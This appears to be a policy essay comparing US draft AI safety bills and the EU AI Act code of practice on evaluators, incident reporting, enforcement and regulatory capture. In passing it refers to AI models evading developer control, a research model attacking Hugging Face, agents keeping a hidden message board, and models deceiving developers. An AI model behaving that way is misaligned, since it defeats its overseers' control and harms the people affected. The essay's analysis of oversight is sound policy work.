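On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model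 evading its developer's controls".

Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate each company and its frontier models. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. He also warns that passing it could prevent stronger laws. Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June.

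Hashim's warning about timing is plausible, since Moe found that early choices about an agency's structure tend to last. The draft names a model's escape from control as a danger, but the threshold is so high that neither the Hugging Face attack nor the visa applications would have come close to meeting it. Officials would therefore seldom have a case to work on.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union already has a version of these duties. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Companies that follow it must examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code's description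 of loss of control mentions misalignment, deception and resistance to having goals changed.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show the Commission some other way of meeting its obligations under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harms. These deadlines work for accidents and hacks, but none obviously applies to a model that deceives its developer without damaging anything. The company should still consider such behavior when it assesses the model.

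The AI Office, which opened within the Commission in 2024, oversees the code. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to tell how firmly officials would use them against a large American company.

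The European arrangement gives officials a written purpose and the authority to make decisions, whereas the European Food Safety Authority can only advise. But the AI Office also promotes European AI, and the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. It is much less certain to cover an unreleased American research model, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

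### The proposals side by side

In the table, the FRONTIER entries on incidents and outside enforcement come from the July text.

| Proposal | Misalignment or loss of control | Who holds the duty | Who evaluates models | Who can enforce it from outside | What an incident triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Covers human oversight and unintended actions | An enlarged CAISI and the commerce secretary | Government staff inside companies | Injured third parties, through liability | A report, and a halt in an emergency |
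| MONITOR Act | Sponsor cites lost control of agents | A new regulator in Commerce | Private verifiers | States, under their own laws | A possible block |
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control and deceiving the developer are reportable | A new under secretary in Commerce | Licensed private verifiers | State attorneys general | A report in 72 hours, and possible suspension |
| Kill switch bill | Loss of control is a ground for shutdown | Homeland Security, with CISA | No reported plan to hire evaluators | No reported outside role | A shutdown order |
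| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Broad definition that includes unintended goals | A new program in the Energy Department | Government staff and outside assessors | None specified | Evidence for a permanent oversight plan |
| Anthropic draft | Evading controls is a listed danger | Commerce Department | Registered private evaluators | No reported outside role | A report in 72 hours if risk is imminent |
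| EU code and AI Act | One of four risks to assess | The AI Office | Its own staff and outside evaluators | A panel of scientists can send alerts | A report in 2 to 15 days, and possible withdrawal |

Other members of Congress want to build on CAISI with a narrower mandate. In June the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put the center into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (House Science Committee, 2026).

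A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop new AI models by themselves. Rep. Whitesides's office describes it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The duty would be small, but CAISI's staff could start on it quickly.

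### Government evaluators or private verifiers

The SAFE draft would bring people who understand AI models into government, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave most of them in private organizations. This matters for mission change because new professionals influenced the Forest Service and the Antitrust Division by working inside them, and some eventually gained authority over others. An official who only licenses verifiers may come to see checking the verifiers' paperwork as the core task.

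Evaluators inside a company could also see things that a test of a finished model would miss. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares them to Pentagon officials stationed in weapons factories, who watch the work as it happens. It also cites federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. An evaluator at OpenAI in May might have heard about the agents' message board from the team that found it and asked what else the agents were doing.

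But people who work in a company every day can start to think like its employees. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine how it had supervised large banks before the financial crisis. He found that examiners were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to raise concerns. The government could move evaluators between companies every year or two, as the Forest Service moved its rangers, though with each move the evaluators would lose some of the knowledge that made them useful.

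Private verifiers can pay better than the government and may recruit faster, but under the July FRONTIER text each company chooses its own verifier, so one with a reputation for harsh reports could lose business to a more lenient one. To limit this risk, the text requires verifiers to be independent of the industry and lets the government revoke their licenses. It also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, which might attract more applicants but removes one reason for verifiers to be careful.

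The Federal Aviation Administration's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how delegation can fail. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the work, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's staff, but an agency that delegates most of its technical work can still lose the expertise it needs to recognize a bad report.

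The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than assessments by a private industry built from scratch. Ten evaluators in each of five companies would be 50 people, about half the technical staff of the British institute. They would be hard to hire at American civil service salaries, but Congress could raise pay more easily than it could end a private verifier's dependence on its customers.

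### Routine work and emergency powers

An emergency power is useful but does little to give an agency a new core task. If Homeland Security issued one shutdown order in five years, its officials would spend nearly all their time on other work. FEMA's history there suggests that they might neglect a rare danger that competes with terrorism or ordinary hacking for their attention.

Licensing has the opposite problem, because it creates so much routine work that officials may pay attention to little else. In its early years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was so busy reviewing designs that it learned too little from operating plants. MONITOR's regulator could similarly become skilled at deciding whether a model may go on sale but learn little about what it does afterward. SAFE and the July FRONTIER text also cover models that a company uses internally, which matters because OpenAI's research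 model attacked Hugging Face before any release.

The incident reports in FRONTIER would give officials regular work on misalignment itself. Officials could compare cases from several companies and check whether similar training preceded them. The July text would be better if it also covered near misses and small deceptions of customers. Companies may object that this would produce thousands of reports, but the government could ask for brief monthly counts of minor cases and full accounts of serious ones.

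### Who could object to a careless regulator

The National Environmental Policy Act changed agencies mainly where outsiders could read an impact statement and sue over it. The July FRONTIER text has a partial equivalent. State attorneys general could receive incident reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day, so they could act on a violation that a federal official ignored. Companies would also have to publish redacted versions of their verifiers' reports, and the attorneys general could ask for a review of excessive redactions.

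These suits would be against companies, however. The text would give residents no comparable right to challenge the regulator for accepting an assessment they thought was poor. Employees might be the best-informed critics. The July text would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but it would not protect a company's employees from retaliation for reporting them.

SAFE's liability rule would give injured people their own reason to investigate. Insurers and corporate lawyers might then press a developer to reduce unintended behavior even if regulators had lost interest. But a lawsuit after an injury is a poor remedy for very large harms, and most victims of a small deception would never discover it. Liability therefore works best as an addition to inspections.

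### Writing tests into law too early

Researchers do not yet know how to measure misalignment reliably. A statute that required today's tests could leave officials checking the wrong things for decades, because there may not be a coalition strong enough to amend the law when it needs changing. Companies would also learn to pass the tests, and good scores could give the public false confidence.

Congress can avoid much of this by writing the duty into law and leaving the methods to officials. The July FRONTIER text would have the under secretary review the rules for companies' safety frameworks every year and revoke a verifier's license if its methods became obsolete. SAFE's sponsors also want their bill to adapt as the technology changes. But flexible wording makes it easier for a reluctant agency to do very little, as the Soil Conservation Service did with its environmental duty. A reasonable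 compromise would be for the law to specify the questions officials must answer in public, such as whether a model has deceived its developer, but not the test they must use.

The July text would let the under secretary raise, but not lower, the amount of computing power that brings a model under the law, now 10²⁶ operations. Training is becoming more efficient, so a later model might fall below that threshold and be just as dangerous. Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

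### How long a new body would take

The AI Futures Project and others expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers within a year or two, while a new regulator would need time to write rules and hire people. SAFE's 18 months is the most visible delay, but FRONTIER might not be faster. Under its July text, officials would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers and would then have to license one. The largest developers would have up to a year after that to hire a verifier. If everyone used all the time allowed, the first assessments would begin more than 18 months after the law passed.

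A deadline for the regulator can also weaken the duty. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI does not finish in time, the company may proceed, so the rule is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to meet its deadlines.

Defenders of the bills can reply that waiting would not shorten the delay. The EPA threatened cities with legal action within days of opening, partly because it had inherited programs and staff. CAISI already has evaluators and agreements with companies, so Congress could give it money and a duty now and add the larger powers later. The emergency orders in SAFE would cover some of the gap. They would be more useful if CAISI had a few people inside the companies during the 18 months, because the secretary cannot halt a model that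 the government doesn't know about.

### Capture and misuse

A powerful regulator could end up serving the companies it oversees. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the government, its parent, the Commerce Department, exists to promote American business, and many qualified evaluators will have worked for an AI company or hope to work for one. Giving regulation and promotion to separate agencies may not solve this, as the offshore drilling bureaus showed. Publishing evaluations and letting states sue would help more, since a company would then have to win over many officials with different interests.

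A commerce secretary could also abuse the power by blocking a model because its developer had criticized the president, or by threatening to block one during a negotiation. The export controls of June 2026 make this a realistic worry.

The U.S. House text of FRONTIER has several safeguards against this. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a company that applied for a hearing could get a decision within 30 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The secretary would have to give written reasons and inform Congress. The text would also stop the government, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That could make the June controls harder to repeat, although officials might give a different reason.

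Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. Forty-five days is a long time to lose in the AI business, but a court case before any order could take too long in a fast-moving incident. FRONTIER's arrangement seems the better balance if the secretary has competent advice, but the text only requires the secretary to consult the under secretary, whose advice the secretary can ignore.

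### Giving the work to existing agencies

Homeland Security can already respond to attacks on infrastructure, and the Energy Department has national laboratories, supercomputers and long experience with classified tests. Either could probably start sooner than a new office, which would have to set up a payroll system and find a building. Britain improved offshore oversight by moving it to an agency that already specialized in preventing accidents.

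No American agency has a core task that fits AI misalignment as well as workplace safety fit the regulation of oil platforms. Staff at CISA know how to contain a hostile program, and staff at the laboratories know how to test dangerous technology, but neither group earns its reputation by finding out why a model pursued a goal nobody gave it. If Congress gave the job to either, it would also need to fund specialists in that question and put some of those specialists in charge of decisions.

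The Energy Department has a stronger claim to the duty than CAISI, because the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give it a program whose definition fits the problem. But the department also promotes AI for scientific research, and its laboratories might value a more capable model over a better-understood one. CAISI's work is closer to what is needed, and it has employed alignment researchers, but it is much smaller. Giving CAISI the duty and letting it use the laboratories' computers and secure facilities would avoid duplicating them, as long as the agreement survived the first dispute over whose tests had priority.
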